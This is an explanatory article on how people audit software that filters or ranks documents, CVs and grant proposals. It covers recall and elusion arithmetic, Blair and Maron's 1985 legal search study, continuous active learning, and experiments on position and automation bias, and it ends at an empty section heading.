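# How people audit AI systems that filter or rank information, and how they find what was left out

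## What filters and rankers do, and why their omissions are hard to see

Many computer systems select or rank material when there is too much for anyone to read in full. Search engines rank web pages, recruitment software ranks job applications, social networks rank posts, and language models summarize long documents. In most of these settings a person still makes the important decision, but bases it on the material the system put forward. Auditing such a system means finding out what it left out or ranked too low for anyone to reach, and whether any of that mattered.

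Litigation is one of the oldest and best measured examples. In many countries each side in a civil case must hand over the documents that bear on the dispute, a duty lawyers call discovery, and most of those documents are now electronic. *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review*, by O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, calculates that one reviewer, reading roughly 300 documents a day, would need nine years without a day off to find the relevant emails among a million. The paper's own case was an Irish lawsuit over the failure of an insurance company, for which the plaintiff's side gathered more than 300 million documents. Nobody reads a collection of that size, so software has to pick the small part that people will read.

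A filter passes some items to a person and withholds the rest. The simplest kind is a keyword search, which might send a lawyer only the emails that contain chosen words. A ranker puts items in the order a person will see them, usually by scoring how likely each one is to be relevant. In legal review, the software typically learns to score from examples that people have already labelled. A ranker doesn't withhold anything itself, but it acts as a filter once the reader stops. The cutoff is the point in the ranking below which no person reads, and it may come from a written rule, a budget, the length of a results page or fatigue. The items below it are the set-aside items, which lawyers also call the null set or the discard pile.

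A relevant item is one that the person would have wanted to see, by a standard fixed before the audit. The standard has to come first because competent people disagree about what is relevant. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, report that when two equally good teams label the same documents, each accepts no more than about 70% of what the other marked as relevant. An auditor who chose the standard after seeing the results could make almost any system look good or bad.

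A reviewer decides whether the document on the screen is relevant, whether it is confidential, and whether it goes to the other side. An auditor tests whether the whole process surfaces what it should, and so has to read documents that no reviewer would otherwise have seen. The Future Society/IEEE's *Model Protocol of Electronically Stored Information (ESI)*, a 2023 guide for legal practitioners, has lawyers check any step that removes documents before review begins by comparing the number of relevant documents the step let through with the number it removed. A sample can be used to estimate how much the process found, but the guide treats whether that amount reflects a reasonable effort as a legal question, which depends on the rules of procedure and what is at stake.

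### Four measures from one table

Suppose the lawyer's filter shows 5,000 of the million emails and someone knows the true status of every email, though in practice no one ever does.

| | Relevant | Irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | 4,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Withheld | 6,000 | 989,000 | 995,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Prevalence is the share of the whole collection that is relevant (10,000 of 1,000,000, or 1%). Precision is the share of items marked relevant, here the ones shown, that really are relevant (4,000 of 5,000, or 80%). Recall is the share of all relevant items that the process found (4,000 of 10,000, or 40%). The elusion rate is the share of set-aside items that are relevant (6,000 of 995,000, or about 0.6%).

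Precision tends to fall as recall rises. Relativity's *Review validation statistics*, a help page for a legal review platform, explains that requiring a higher score before a document counts as relevant generally raises precision and lowers recall, and that requiring a lower score does the reverse.

The elusion rate is the figure most likely to mislead. "Only six in a thousand of the discarded emails were relevant" sounds like success, and yet this filter lost 60% of what the lawyer needed. The reason is that relevant emails were rare to begin with. A filter that picked its 5,000 emails at random would have an elusion rate of about 1%, the same as the prevalence, so 0.6% is more than halfway from perfection to pure chance. The relation between the measures is:

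recall = 1 − (elusion rate × share of the collection set aside) ÷ prevalence

With the numbers above, that is 1 − (0.00603 × 0.995) ÷ 0.01, or 0.40. Suppose a different filter sets aside 800,000 of the million emails with an elusion rate of 0.5%, and so misses 4,000 relevant ones. With that same elusion rate, its recall is 96% if the collection held 100,000 relevant emails, but only 20% if it held 5,000. A recall of 20% is what would be expected from showing the lawyer a random fifth of the emails.

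People also miss relevant items that the system puts on their screens, which the discussion so far has counted as found. End-to-end recall accounts for losses by both the system and the human reviewers. These losses compound because each stage works only on what the previous one let through. Grossman and Cormack give the example of a keyword search, a learned ranker and a team of reviewers used in sequence. If each finds 70% of the relevant documents that reach it, together they find 34%.

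The elusion rate does not count relevant documents that reviewers wrongly reject. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* describes a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave in which a sample of the set-aside documents contained nothing relevant, so the software reported 100% recall. An expert then judged a random sample of the entire collection, without knowing how the process had classed each document, and recall came out at 64% because reviewers had marked relevant documents as irrelevant. The article's writer works for an e-discovery company and has argued against relying on elusion samples since 2013, but his interests do not affect the arithmetic.

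### Four places where an item can disappear

The table covers only the documents that somebody put into the collection. If nobody copied an email from a phone, the table doesn't count it, and a process can reach 100% recall on the collection while missing it. The collected documents sometimes contain clues to these gaps. ACEDS lists several that a suspicious opponent can look for: people who sent or received important messages but whose own files nobody searched, internal databases that appear in the correspondence but that the lawyers never mentioned, and phrases like "see attached" with no attachment.

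Withholding is the loss counted in the table. The email is in the collection, but the filter doesn't match it, so it stays unread. Reading more of the top results won't help, because the email isn't in the results.

A ranker loses a relevant item through wrong deprioritisation, which means placing it so low that a person reads it late or not at all. The item is still available, and moving the cutoff down would recover it, though people would have to read more. The harm from the delay depends on the setting. An email that surfaces a week late may still be useful to a lawyer, but a scan that shows bleeding or a warning about a child may be useless by then.

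Finally, even when a document reaches the system, a summary can leave out the one fact that mattered. A log would still record that document as processed. To audit summaries with the same table, an auditor has to count facts instead of documents.

### Errors that somebody sees and errors that nobody sees

Readers see only one of the two kinds of mistake in the table. Each of the 1,000 irrelevant emails that the filter showed takes up some of a reader's time, and the reader notices, marks it as irrelevant and perhaps complains. Measuring precision therefore takes almost no extra work. The 6,000 wrongly withheld emails never reach a reader, and the record of the review contains no trace of them. Occasionally one turns up later by another route, for instance when the other side produces its own copy, but nobody can count on that.

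One result is misplaced confidence. Don Swanson, an early researcher on text searching, wrote in 1960 of a "fallacy of abundance", in which so much turns up on any subject that little seems to remain hidden. Blair (1996), in *STAIRS Redux*, quotes the passage and adds that on a large system it is hard to write a sensible query that returns nothing relevant, so nearly every search feels like a success. Unseen omissions probably affect design too, because a team that adjusts its filter in response to complaints will hear mostly about junk, and the easy fix is a stricter filter, which withholds more.

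Auditors can miss omissions too. To measure recall, the share of relevant items that the system returned, they have to search for the relevant items it withheld. An auditor who searches carelessly finds few of these and reports high recall, and Blair remarks drily that a sloppy evaluator could build a career on always delivering such good news.

### What the lawyers believed in 1985

The classic demonstration is Blair and Maron's *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (1985), which studied the use of STAIRS, an IBM program that found documents by the words in them, in a large lawsuit. The database held just under 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages, which a company had assembled for its defence. According to Blair, the case was San Francisco's $237 million claim against the builders of the Bay Area Rapid Transit system over cost overruns,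 missed deadlines and poor performance. Later accounts, including Grossman and Cormack's, often describe it as a case about a train accident, but the accident was only one of the matters the lawyers searched for.

The two principal defence attorneys wrote 51 requests for information. Two paralegals who knew both the case and the software turned each request into queries, ran them and sent copies of the results to the lawyer, who graded every document as vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant. The lawyer could ask for further searches any number of times. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that the results were satisfactory. Under the lawyers' own rule, this meant they believed they had more than 75% of the relevant documents.

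Blair and Maron then began to measure recall. For most requests, under 2% of the documents in the database were relevant, so a random sample small enough to read would have contained too few of them. They instead sampled where misses were likely. If a successful query had required four terms together, they took the documents that contained only one, two or three of those terms and grouped them by which terms they contained, which gives 14 groups. They sent random samples from the groups to the lawyers, who did not know that these differed from ordinary search results. They also resubmitted some batches as a check, and the lawyers' grades were almost perfectly consistent.

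Excluding 11 control requests, the 40 searches averaged 79% precision and 20% recall. Only one passed the 75% mark for recall, at 78.7%; the next best reached 50% and the worst 2.8%. These recall figures are upper limits because relevant documents outside the sampled groups were not counted, and Blair and Maron thought they might have found fewer than half of the relevant documents the searches missed.

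The material the lawyers missed included vital documents. *Full Text Retrieval* (Blair, 1986) reports that the lawyers had said they needed every vital document but got about 48% of them on average, with a margin of error of nearly 15 percentage points either way. That average excludes 13 requests for which neither the searches nor the samples found any vital documents. If the database held at least one for each of those requests, the average would fall to about 33%.

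The searches failed because people did not use the words the searchers expected. The lawyers looked for documents about an accident by searching for "accident" and several names. Critics of the company wrote "accident", but people who had been involved, and who might have been to blame, tended to write of an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". The minutes of one meeting opened with the remark that everyone knew why they were there. The search was therefore weakest on the people whose papers the lawyers might most have wanted to see. For another request, the researchers found five different names for one piece of equipment, spent more than 40 hours at the terminal and stopped only because they ran out of time.

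The lawyers did not notice how much the searches had missed because the results they saw were good. They could recognise an important document when they read one, but no one can list from memory what 350,000 pages contain. There is only weak evidence that they mistook high precision for high recall. Blair points out that they sometimes asked for more searching when the first results were almost all relevant, and sometimes declared themselves satisfied after precision had dropped sharply. Having paralegals run the searches was not clearly the problem either. When a lawyer took over the terminal for five of the requests, average recall was 15%, against the paralegals' 11%, a difference well within chance. The opposing side also seems to have overestimated the searches. Blair writes that the company's apparent command of its documents helped to persuade the city to settle.

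In *Another Look at Automatic Text-Retrieval Systems* (1986), Salton objected that Blair and Maron's result was not unusual, and was even rather good. An earlier evaluation of Medlars, a medical literature service with human indexing, had found almost the same result for narrow searches, with 19% recall at 80% precision. Broad searches had reached 89% recall, but only a fifth of what the user had to read was relevant. Salton added that Blair and Maron had no basis for preferring human indexing to text search, because they had tested no rival system. This second criticism is fair. The comparison with Medlars is weaker, because the Medlars recall estimates came from methods that Swanson considered biased. Neither criticism addresses the gap between the 75% recall that the lawyers believed they had and the 20% that they had.

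Most later tests of keyword searching also found that it missed most of the relevant documents. Grossman and Cormack cite averages of 22% and 24% found in the 2007 and 2008 legal trials of the Text REtrieval Conference, which is run by the US standards institute NIST, though the average in the 2006 trial was 57%. Software that learns from labelled examples does not need a lawyer to guess the phrase "unfortunate situation", and they report that two newer methods, including one that learns this way, did at least as well as people reading every document. (They hold the trademark on the learning method they recommend, and they concede that most of the newer methods in the trials did worse than manual review.) The 20% figure therefore applies to keyword searching and is little guide to how current rankers perform. The overconfidence is harder to blame on old software, because it came from seeing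 only what the search returned. In a 2009 experiment by Maureen Dostert and Diane Kelly, which Grossman and Cormack also cite, most participants thought they had found between 51% and 60% of the relevant documents, but on average they had found 7%.

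## How the work is divided between automated ordering and human readers

Whether anyone can catch an omission depends on what people read after the software has run. Of three offices using the same ranking program, one might have staff open every file, another the first fifty, and a third only the files with doubtful scores. An auditor has to look in the unread files, which are those ranked below the first fifty in the second office and those with clear scores in the third.

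### Six common arrangements

In the most cautious arrangement, the software orders the items and people read all of them. People can then miss a relevant item only if nobody collected it or a reader fails to recognise it. More often, people read in order and stop before the end. They miss any relevant items further down, but they have seen how quickly relevant items were becoming less frequent. Formal rules exist for choosing the stopping point, though many readers stop when they run out of time.

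A hard cutoff sets in advance which items people will read, such as the top 50 results, every score above 70, or every document that matches a keyword query. Nobody reads the items just below the cutoff, so nobody learns whether any are relevant, and the rule itself gives little indication. In *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* (2014), Cormack and Grossman measured how many of the relevant documents were matched by keyword queries from four real legal matters. The side requesting the documents had written or negotiated the queries. A query with nine terms matched 95% of the relevant documents, while one with 46 terms matched only 26%.

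Software can also clear the cases that look safest, such as scans that appear normal, and leave people to read the rest. This saves a lot of time when most cases are routine. But if a case looks routine to the software and isn't, the people reading the rest never see it.

The person can also work first, with software checking afterward. The "la Caixa" Foundation, a Spanish charity that funds medical research, describes an example in the evaluation guidelines for its 2026 HealthCare Research Call. When an expert submits a report on a grant proposal, a program checks the report for errors and inconsistencies, and the expert decides whether to act on what it flags. A mistake remains if the program misses it or the expert dismisses a correct warning. Because the expert has already read the proposal, the program can't keep the expert from seeing any of it, but it doesn't reduce the expert's reading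 either.

Under deferral, the software decides the cases in which its confidence is high and passes the rest to a person. *Human-on-the-Loop Orchestration for AI-Assisted Legal Discovery* (2026) proposes this for AI agents that search and classify legal documents in many steps, with a lawyer stepping in only when the agent's uncertainty crosses a threshold. The method misses mistakes made with high confidence, because they never reach the lawyer. Each step builds on the one before, so a single wrong classification can affect hundreds of later decisions before anyone notices. If the software decides 9,000 of 10,000 documents alone and gets 98% of them right, it makes 180 errors that no lawyer sees, however carefully the lawyer reviews the other 1,000.

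Real systems often use several of these arrangements in sequence. In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of AI in recruitment, Zhao and Wei (2026) separate candidate retrieval, filtering, ranking and decision-making. They point out that accuracy on fixed candidate-job pairs shows little about whether a system can reach the right people. A model could judge every pair correctly even if an earlier search step missed the best applicant.

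### The arithmetic of limited attention

Take a pile of 1,000 items, of which 100 are relevant, and a reviewer who has time to read 200. The ranker is fairly good and puts 70 of the relevant items among those 200. No reviewer, however careful, can then exceed 70% recall. One who recognises 90% of the relevant items they see will find 63:

end-to-end recall = share of relevant items that reach the reader × share of those that the reader recognises = 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63

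The possible improvements differ greatly in value.

| Situation | Relevant items found, of 100 |
|---|---|
| As described | 63 |
| A second reviewer, who misses items independently, reads the same 200 | 69 |
| The reviewer never misses anything | 70 |
| The ranker puts all 100 relevant items in the first 200 | 90 |
| The pile is in random order | 18 |

Of the 37 relevant items lost, 30 are among the 800 that nobody opened and 7 are among the 200 that the reviewer read. Rechecking the reviewer's work is easier to organise than checking the unopened items, but it can recover only the 7.

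An earlier keyword search would lower the total again. If the search had matched only 100 of 125 relevant documents, the reviewer would have found 63 of the 125, or about 50% (0.80 × 0.70 × 0.90). The reviewer's 90% rate in a test on easy documents also may not hold for the documents that a ranker delivers.

Some evaluation measures account for the limited time people have to review documents. *A Sequential Decision Framework for Evaluating LLM-Guided Search* (2026) describes recall relative to a judging budget, the number of documents that people can assess in the time or effort available. In the paper's own results, the budget equals the number of relevant documents, so only a perfect ranking could score 100%.

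Reading depth is the share of the pile that a reader must read, in the given order, to reach the recall they want. In the example, 70% recall takes a reading depth of at most 20%.

### How continuous active learning re-ranks the pile

In continuous active learning, the order changes while people read, because the software uses every label a reader gives to re-rank the unread documents. *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2015) describes a version that can start from one relevant document, or from an invented one based on the description of what the lawyer wants. The software adds 100 random documents and provisionally treats them as irrelevant, which is a fairly safe guess when relevant documents are rare. It trains a classifier to distinguish them from the starting document, scores the collection and shows a person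 the highest-scoring document.

The person labels that document as relevant or irrelevant, and the software adds it to the training examples. The software then discards the 100 random documents, draws a new set, trains again and produces a new order. The first batch is a single document, and each later batch is about a tenth larger than the one before. The process repeats until the people in charge decide they have found enough.

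Cormack and Grossman's 2014 study compared continuous active learning with methods that train a classifier first and then fix the order, using eight simulated legal reviews of collections of roughly 290,000 to 1.1 million documents. Continuous active learning reached 75% recall after people had read between 4,000 and 18,000 documents, or about 0.8% to 4.4% of the collection. On the largest collection, it needed 11,000 documents. Training on randomly chosen documents needed 85,000, even when the researchers used hindsight to pick the best amount of training. Training on the documents that the classifier found hardest needed 12,000, but this depended on knowing when to stop training. Stopping after 2,000 training documents raised the total to 210,000.

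Relevant documents turned up quickly at first. The rate dropped noticeably past about 70% recall and was close to zero between 80% and 100%. Stopping early therefore mostly misses the documents that look least like those already found.

A learned ranker can also miss a whole type of document. Cormack and Grossman imagine a collection of a million emails and 100,000 spreadsheets in which 1% of each are relevant. A random training sample of 1,100 documents would contain about ten relevant emails but only about one relevant spreadsheet, and quite possibly none. The classifier might then rank all spreadsheets low. They doubt that continuous active learning would keep missing them, because the search moves on to harder documents once the easy ones run out. That depends on people reading long enough and on a reasonable starting sample. In one simulation, a random starting sample of 1,000 documents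 contained only two relevant ones, and reaching 75% recall then required reviewing 637,000 documents, compared with 6,000 when the starting sample came from a simple keyword search.

The simulated readers were fallible because their labels came from earlier human reviews, but the method still worked. For four of the eight reviews, though, the researchers treated a document as relevant only if lawyers had eventually handed it over. The recall figures for those four reviews therefore can't account for relevant documents that the original lawyers never found.

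Continuous active learning remains competitive with generative AI, according to its inventors, Cormack and Grossman. Redgrave's 2026 study reported 88% recall for a generative AI tool and 64% for an older machine-learning tool. Cormack and Grossman reanalysed the data in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (2026) and objected that the two figures came from methods with different objectives. After adjusting for such differences, they found the generative tool comparable to manual review. They also report that continuous active learning matched the best results with less effort, using only 2,000 labels from first-pass reviewers.

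### An audit of a tool that orders job applications

*Prioritize, Don't Decide* (Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues, 2026) audits a CV sorter that runs on AcademicTransfer, a Dutch platform for academic jobs. A hiring committee member pastes in the job advert, uploads the CVs and gets a suggested reading order, based at first on how closely each CV matches the advert. Once the member has labelled three CVs as relevant and three as irrelevant, a small model starts learning from the labels and re-ranks the CVs after each new label. The committee makes every decision about the candidates.

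The people who built the tool also audited it, without running a user study. They had a language model write 300 CVs for a real assistant professor post in computer science, 75 in each of four grades of suitability, and counted the top two grades as relevant. They then entered some of the known grades as labels, in place of a committee's judgements.

A reader following the tool's order would reach 95% of the relevant CVs after reading 49% of the pile, compared with 63% without any labels and 95% in an arbitrary order. Half of the CVs were relevant, so even a perfect order would have required reading 47.5%. Real piles may have a very different mix, so the 49% figure doesn't carry over to them. When the researchers reduced the relevant share to 10%, a reader would need to read only 16% of the pile, but that was 1.63 times the minimum, up from 1.06 times at the original mix.

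The audit then found that the language model had written longer CVs for stronger candidates. The shortest CV in the top grade had 5,263 characters, and the longest in any other grade had 5,243, so sorting by length alone put all 75 top candidates first. With a measure that covered only the top of the list, the researchers couldn't distinguish the tool from a sort by length. Sorting by length worked less well further down, where the last relevant CVs were short, and a reader would have had to go through 64% of the pile to find 95% of the relevant CVs. The researchers stopped reporting top-of-list measures for this pool and relied on reading depth instead.

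In a second generated pool, every CV had a budget of 700 to 800 words. With 24 labels, the tool reached 95% recall after 48.2% of the held-out CVs, against a best possible 47.5%. The main result therefore held, but the new pool had its own shortcut. Ranking CVs by how often they mentioned the conferences and journals named in the advert reached 95% recall after 47.7% of the pile, with no labels. The grading rules themselves counted publications in those places. Near-perfect ordering is probably much easier on CVs like these than on real ones, where committees weigh qualities that can't be counted.

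The button that suggested which CV to label next chose the one the model was least certain about, a standard technique called uncertainty sampling. Labelling a CV also means reading it, so each label adds to the reader's work. In simulations with 120 labels, the technique chose only about 22 relevant CVs. Reaching 95% recall means finding 143 of the 150 relevant CVs, so the reader still had about 121 to find and had to read at least 241 of the 300 CVs in total, however well the rest were ranked. The measured figure was 81.7% of the pile, compared with 69.1% when the CVs to label were chosen at random and 65.3% with no labelling.

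The model was fine, but the tool had people read CVs they didn't need to read. Continuous active learning mostly avoids this extra reading because it has people label the items most likely to be relevant, which they need to read anyway. Uncertainty sampling did find all the relevant CVs in the test set, while random labelling missed 3% to 4% of them. The researchers replaced the button with one that draws CVs from the whole range of scores, and they now advise committees to stop after labelling about two dozen.

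A committee member might have trouble judging from the screen alone when to stop labelling CVs. The tool displays a score for how well it reproduces the member's own judgements. In the simulations, a similar score rose from 0.27 at 12 labels to 0.92 at 60, then fell to 0.87 at 120, although the quality of the order hardly changed after 24 labels. The tool divides CVs into four levels at fixed thresholds. As the model's confidence increased, CVs crossed those thresholds without much change in their order, which lowered the score. More powerful language models gave a clearly better order before any CVs were labelled, but made little difference after two dozen labels.

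### When putting items in order becomes deciding

Mohammadi and colleagues describe the tool as one that recommends a reading order but makes no decisions, so its worst failure is a poor order rather than a rejection. That holds if the committee reads every CV to the end. Even then, the order has some effect. Mohammadi and colleagues worry that strong candidates at the bottom of an arbitrary pile "get read last by tired eyes", and the same would happen to strong candidates whom a bad ranking placed last.

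The claim fails when people stop reading early, and the audit's own measure of success depends on them doing so. Reaching 95% of the relevant CVs after half the pile saves reading only if the committee skips the other half, in which case it never reads about seven relevant applicants' CVs. A committee with time for only 100 of the 300 CVs would miss at least 50 of the 150 relevant applicants even with a perfect order, and the ranking would determine which ones.

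A committee has to read CVs in some order. In an arbitrary order, the first 100 CVs would contain only about 50 relevant applicants, while a perfect ranking would show the committee 100. This is a good reason to use a ranker, but the ranker still influences the outcome. Ordering by submission time may place an applicant low for one vacancy and high for the next, whereas a ranker used for many vacancies could place the same kind of applicant low every time. AcademicTransfer's tool reduces that risk by training a new model for each committee, but the same language software produces every starting order.

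Zhao and Wei define selection in recruitment as filtering or assessment that "materially affects access to employment". By that definition, ranking applicants becomes selection once the ranking determines whose CVs get read, even if the law would classify it differently. An auditor can check whether this happened by finding out how far down the list the committee read. AcademicTransfer's tool deletes its session data within eight hours to protect applicants' privacy, so a committee has to export the ranking and keep its own record of the CVs it opened.

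### Grant proposals that software marked for rejection

In a separate funding programme for biomedical research, the "la Caixa" Foundation has gone further than ordering, using software to mark weak proposals for rejection and people to check those rejections. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024), written by people who work for the foundation and its suppliers, describes the process. Three language models, trained on past proposals and their review scores, each sort new proposals into a bottom, middle or top class. The software flags a proposal only if all three models put it in the bottom class. Two experienced evaluators look at each flagged proposal, and it goes on to full peer review if either has a reasonable doubt about rejecting it. Unflagged proposals go straight to peer review, so a good proposal is lost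 at this stage only if the software and both evaluators reject it.

The foundation ran a hidden trial in 2022, in which every eligible proposal still went through normal peer review. It began using the system for real in 2023. The 2025 figures come from a *Nature* news report excerpted in Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*.

| Round | Proposals | Flagged by software | Rescued by evaluators | Removed |
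|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (trial) | 546 | 116 | 30 | 86, on paper only |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 | 63 |
| 2025 | 714 | 122 | 46 | 76 |

The evaluators clearly used their own judgment, overruling the software's suggestions in 26% of cases in 2022, 36% in 2023 and 38% in 2025. It is less clear that they rescued the right proposals, since none of the 65 they rescued in the first two rounds won funding and only one reached the interview stage.

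The hidden trial also exposed two serious mistakes, in which the evaluators rejected proposals that later won funding. The software had flagged one of these proposals, and both evaluators agreed to discard it. The other was among some unflagged proposals that the evaluators also looked at, and in live use it would have gone straight to peer review. Both projects differed a lot from those that usually succeed in the programme. A model trained on past scores is likely to mark down an unusual proposal, and evaluators who have sat on past committees may do the same, in which case a human check adds little protection.

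Losing one winning proposal may still be a decent result. At a success rate of around 5%, about 27 of the 546 proposals would win funding, and removing 86 at random would eliminate about four of them. The screen probably did better than chance, but with numbers this small, luck could explain much of the difference.

The evaluators themselves objected that knowing a proposal was on the rejection list could sway them, and they discussed not being told. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues accept that people have an incentive to agree with software, because then they don't have to justify a different view. They reply that sending a weak proposal to peer review does much less harm than discarding a good one, so evaluators should rescue any proposal they are unsure about rejecting. They argue that hiding the flags would force evaluators to review every proposal in full, which the system is meant to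 avoid. They also say that rejected applicants should be able to appeal, which was not possible when they wrote.

Since 2023 the removed proposals have had no peer review, so the foundation can't tell how many would have won funding. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where people learn the outcomes only for the items somebody selected. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues plan to retrain the models each year and to count previously discarded proposals as examples of the bottom class, even though they have no review score. A wrongly rejected proposal could then train the models to reject similar ones in later rounds. The foundation could catch some of these mistakes by sending a few randomly chosen flagged proposals to peer review each year.

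## How a ranked list or a score changes what reviewers notice

The "la Caixa" evaluators worried that knowing which proposals the software had flagged would sway them. Experiments in several fields suggest they were right. Rankings, alerts and recommendations change which items people read and how closely they examine them, often without people realising it.

### Position bias

Position bias is the tendency to give more attention to items near the top of a list, whatever their merit. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017) cites eye-tracking studies in which people looked longest at the highest search results, and click studies in which they favoured high results even when better ones were lower down. In click data from February 2017, the first three results drew 62.3% of all clicks and the first page drew 88.6%. Click counts alone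 are weak evidence of position bias, since a good search engine puts the best results first. Experiments that reorder the same results are more informative.

In 2015, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published the best-known experiments on whether the order of search results could change how people meant to vote. They ran five, with 4,556 people in the United States and India. Epstein and colleagues' 2017 study repeated one of these with a different election, the 2015 British one. They built a mock search engine with 30 real web pages about the election, 15 favouring David Cameron and 15 favouring Ed Miliband. One group saw the pages ordered from most pro-Cameron to most pro-Miliband, another saw the reverse, and a third saw the two sides alternate. Everyone had up to 15 minutes to open any of the pages, and stated a voting preference before and after searching. In the groups with a biased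 order, the number of people choosing the favoured candidate rose by 39.0%, close to the 37.1% in the original experiment.

These percentages are relative increases, so the changes are smaller than they sound. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, used the same design on other topics and give the raw counts. When the topic was whether AI is useful or dangerous, 124 of 246 people chose the favoured view before searching and 155 did afterwards. That 25% increase is a rise from 50% to 63% of the whole group. Starting from an even split, a 39% increase would be a net change of about 20 people in every 100.

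The effect outside the laboratory is probably smaller. Brookings' *Can search results swing an election* objects that the 2015 calculations applied the same effect to every undecided voter, although some of them don't use search engines to choose a candidate. Participants in the 2017 study couldn't change the search query, and they stated their preferences right after searching. Epstein also campaigns against Google's influence on elections, and his institute ran many of the replications.

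A stronger challenge to explanations of how the effect works comes from *This Is Not What We Ordered* (Draws, Tintarev and colleagues, 2021). The researchers gave people with mild views a single page of ten results on a debated topic, such as whether zoos should exist. Each page had equal numbers of results for and against, in one of three orders that differed in how strongly they favoured one side. The researchers registered their predictions in advance, and found that the order made no detectable difference to how people's attitudes changed. An unplanned analysis suggested that people moved towards whichever view was more common among the results they opened.

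The two sets of results are consistent if order matters mainly because people stop reading. In Epstein's design, the first 15 results all favoured one side. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* reports a similar experiment in which people opened only about four results on average. Someone who opened the first four of Epstein's results would read only one side, while someone given a balanced page of ten would probably see both. On this reading, the ranking influenced people by filtering what they read, even though every page was one click away.

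An answer placed above the list can further reduce how much people read. In the *Answer Bot* experiment, adding an answer box reduced the average number of results opened from 4.25 to 3.35, though the extra shift in voting preferences could have been due to chance. In *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes*, Bink, Schwarz and colleagues (2023) studied the short extracts that search engines show above their results. People tended to adopt the position presented in the extract and use its reasoning.

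### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students monitored gauges during a simulated flight, and some had a computer that prompted them when something needed a response. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, while the gauges were always right and visible to everyone. When the computer failed to prompt, the students who had it responded to only 59% of the events, compared with 97% of the same events for students without it.

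Skitka and colleagues called these misses "omission errors", meaning that a person failed to act. The information was on the screen throughout, but people with the aid had largely stopped looking for it. A filter's omissions are different, because the filter never shows the person the item. People with the aid also made "commission errors", following wrong advice that the gauges contradicted.

A low score or a missing flag can affect reviewers the way the computer's silence affected Skitka's participants. A reviewer who opens a document ranked 900th out of 1,000 has a reason to think it is irrelevant and may skim it, but a log of opened files would still count it as reviewed. Skitka's participants were students doing an unfamiliar task, so the size of the gap may not carry over to experienced lawyers or recruiters. Even so, an auditor shouldn't assume that people checked an item properly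 just because they opened it.

### Rare items are easier to miss

People also miss more of what they are looking for when it seldom appears. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner measured this low-prevalence effect in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), in which people searched cluttered images for a tool. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. After a long run of images without a tool, people gave up on each new image sooner.

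Some of these misses may come from pressing "no" out of habit. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that the effect largely disappeared when people could correct their last answer, because many noticed the mistake at once. In later experiments with X-ray images of luggage, Wolfe's group still found many misses when people could correct themselves, so habit doesn't explain all of them.

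The effect matters for auditing because usually few set-aside items are relevant. Suppose an auditor draws 2,000 set-aside documents, of which 20 are relevant, an elusion rate of 1%. If the readers miss 30% of the relevant ones, they find 14 and report an elusion rate of 0.7%, which makes the filter look better than it is. The same problem could affect someone reading down a ranked list, since relevant documents become scarcer further down and the reader may be least alert when reaching a relevant document that was ranked too low. Reading text differs from scanning images, so the loss could be smaller or larger than 30%.

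### Biased recommendations in CV screening

People can also read every item and still defer to a recommendation. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people in the United States screen invented CVs for 16 occupations, from sales engineer to housekeeper. Each task showed four qualified men and one who was clearly unqualified. Two of the qualified men were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The researchers matched the four qualified CVs as closely as possible in quality and used names and club memberships to signal race.

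Participants had four minutes to choose three candidates for interview. The researchers discarded any task in which someone chose the unqualified candidate, so every decision they analysed came down to rejecting one of the four qualified men. If that man was not White, the decision favoured White candidates. Participants did the first task without AI and the others with recommendations that the researchers had simulated. Some recommendations were even-handed, some had a racial bias modelled on real language models or its mirror image, and some favoured one group every time. These are the estimates for the high-status jobs:

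| Recommendations shown | How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often people did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Even-handed | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately pro-White | 74% | 75% |
| Always pro-White | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Always against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

When the AI was moderately biased, people reproduced its preferences almost exactly. Having a low opinion of the AI did little to protect them from its influence. Among participants who rated its recommendations as poor, the estimated chance of favouring White candidates for a high-status job fell by about 45 percentage points when the AI always recommended the non-White candidates.

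The design probably exaggerates how much people defer. Participants had four minutes to consider four nearly equal candidates, so a recommendation was a convenient tie-breaker, and following it didn't mean choosing a worse candidate. Most participants were not professional recruiters, and nobody's job depended on their choices. People might resist a bad recommendation more when one candidate is clearly better. But near-ties are common in real hiring, and a small preference that decides them all the same way can exclude many people from one group.

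Wilson and colleagues also had some participants first take an implicit association test, a sorting exercise that measures how readily someone links race with status. Those participants chose against the usual stereotypes about 13% more often, but none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant, so the effect needs more testing before the exercise can be considered a remedy.

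Evidence from a real recruitment platform also suggests that people can be fairer than the software. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compares candidate lists that recruiters made by searching a CV database with lists from AI matching. The recruiters' lists were fairer by gender, and more deliberation was associated with fairer results.

### When an extra signal helps

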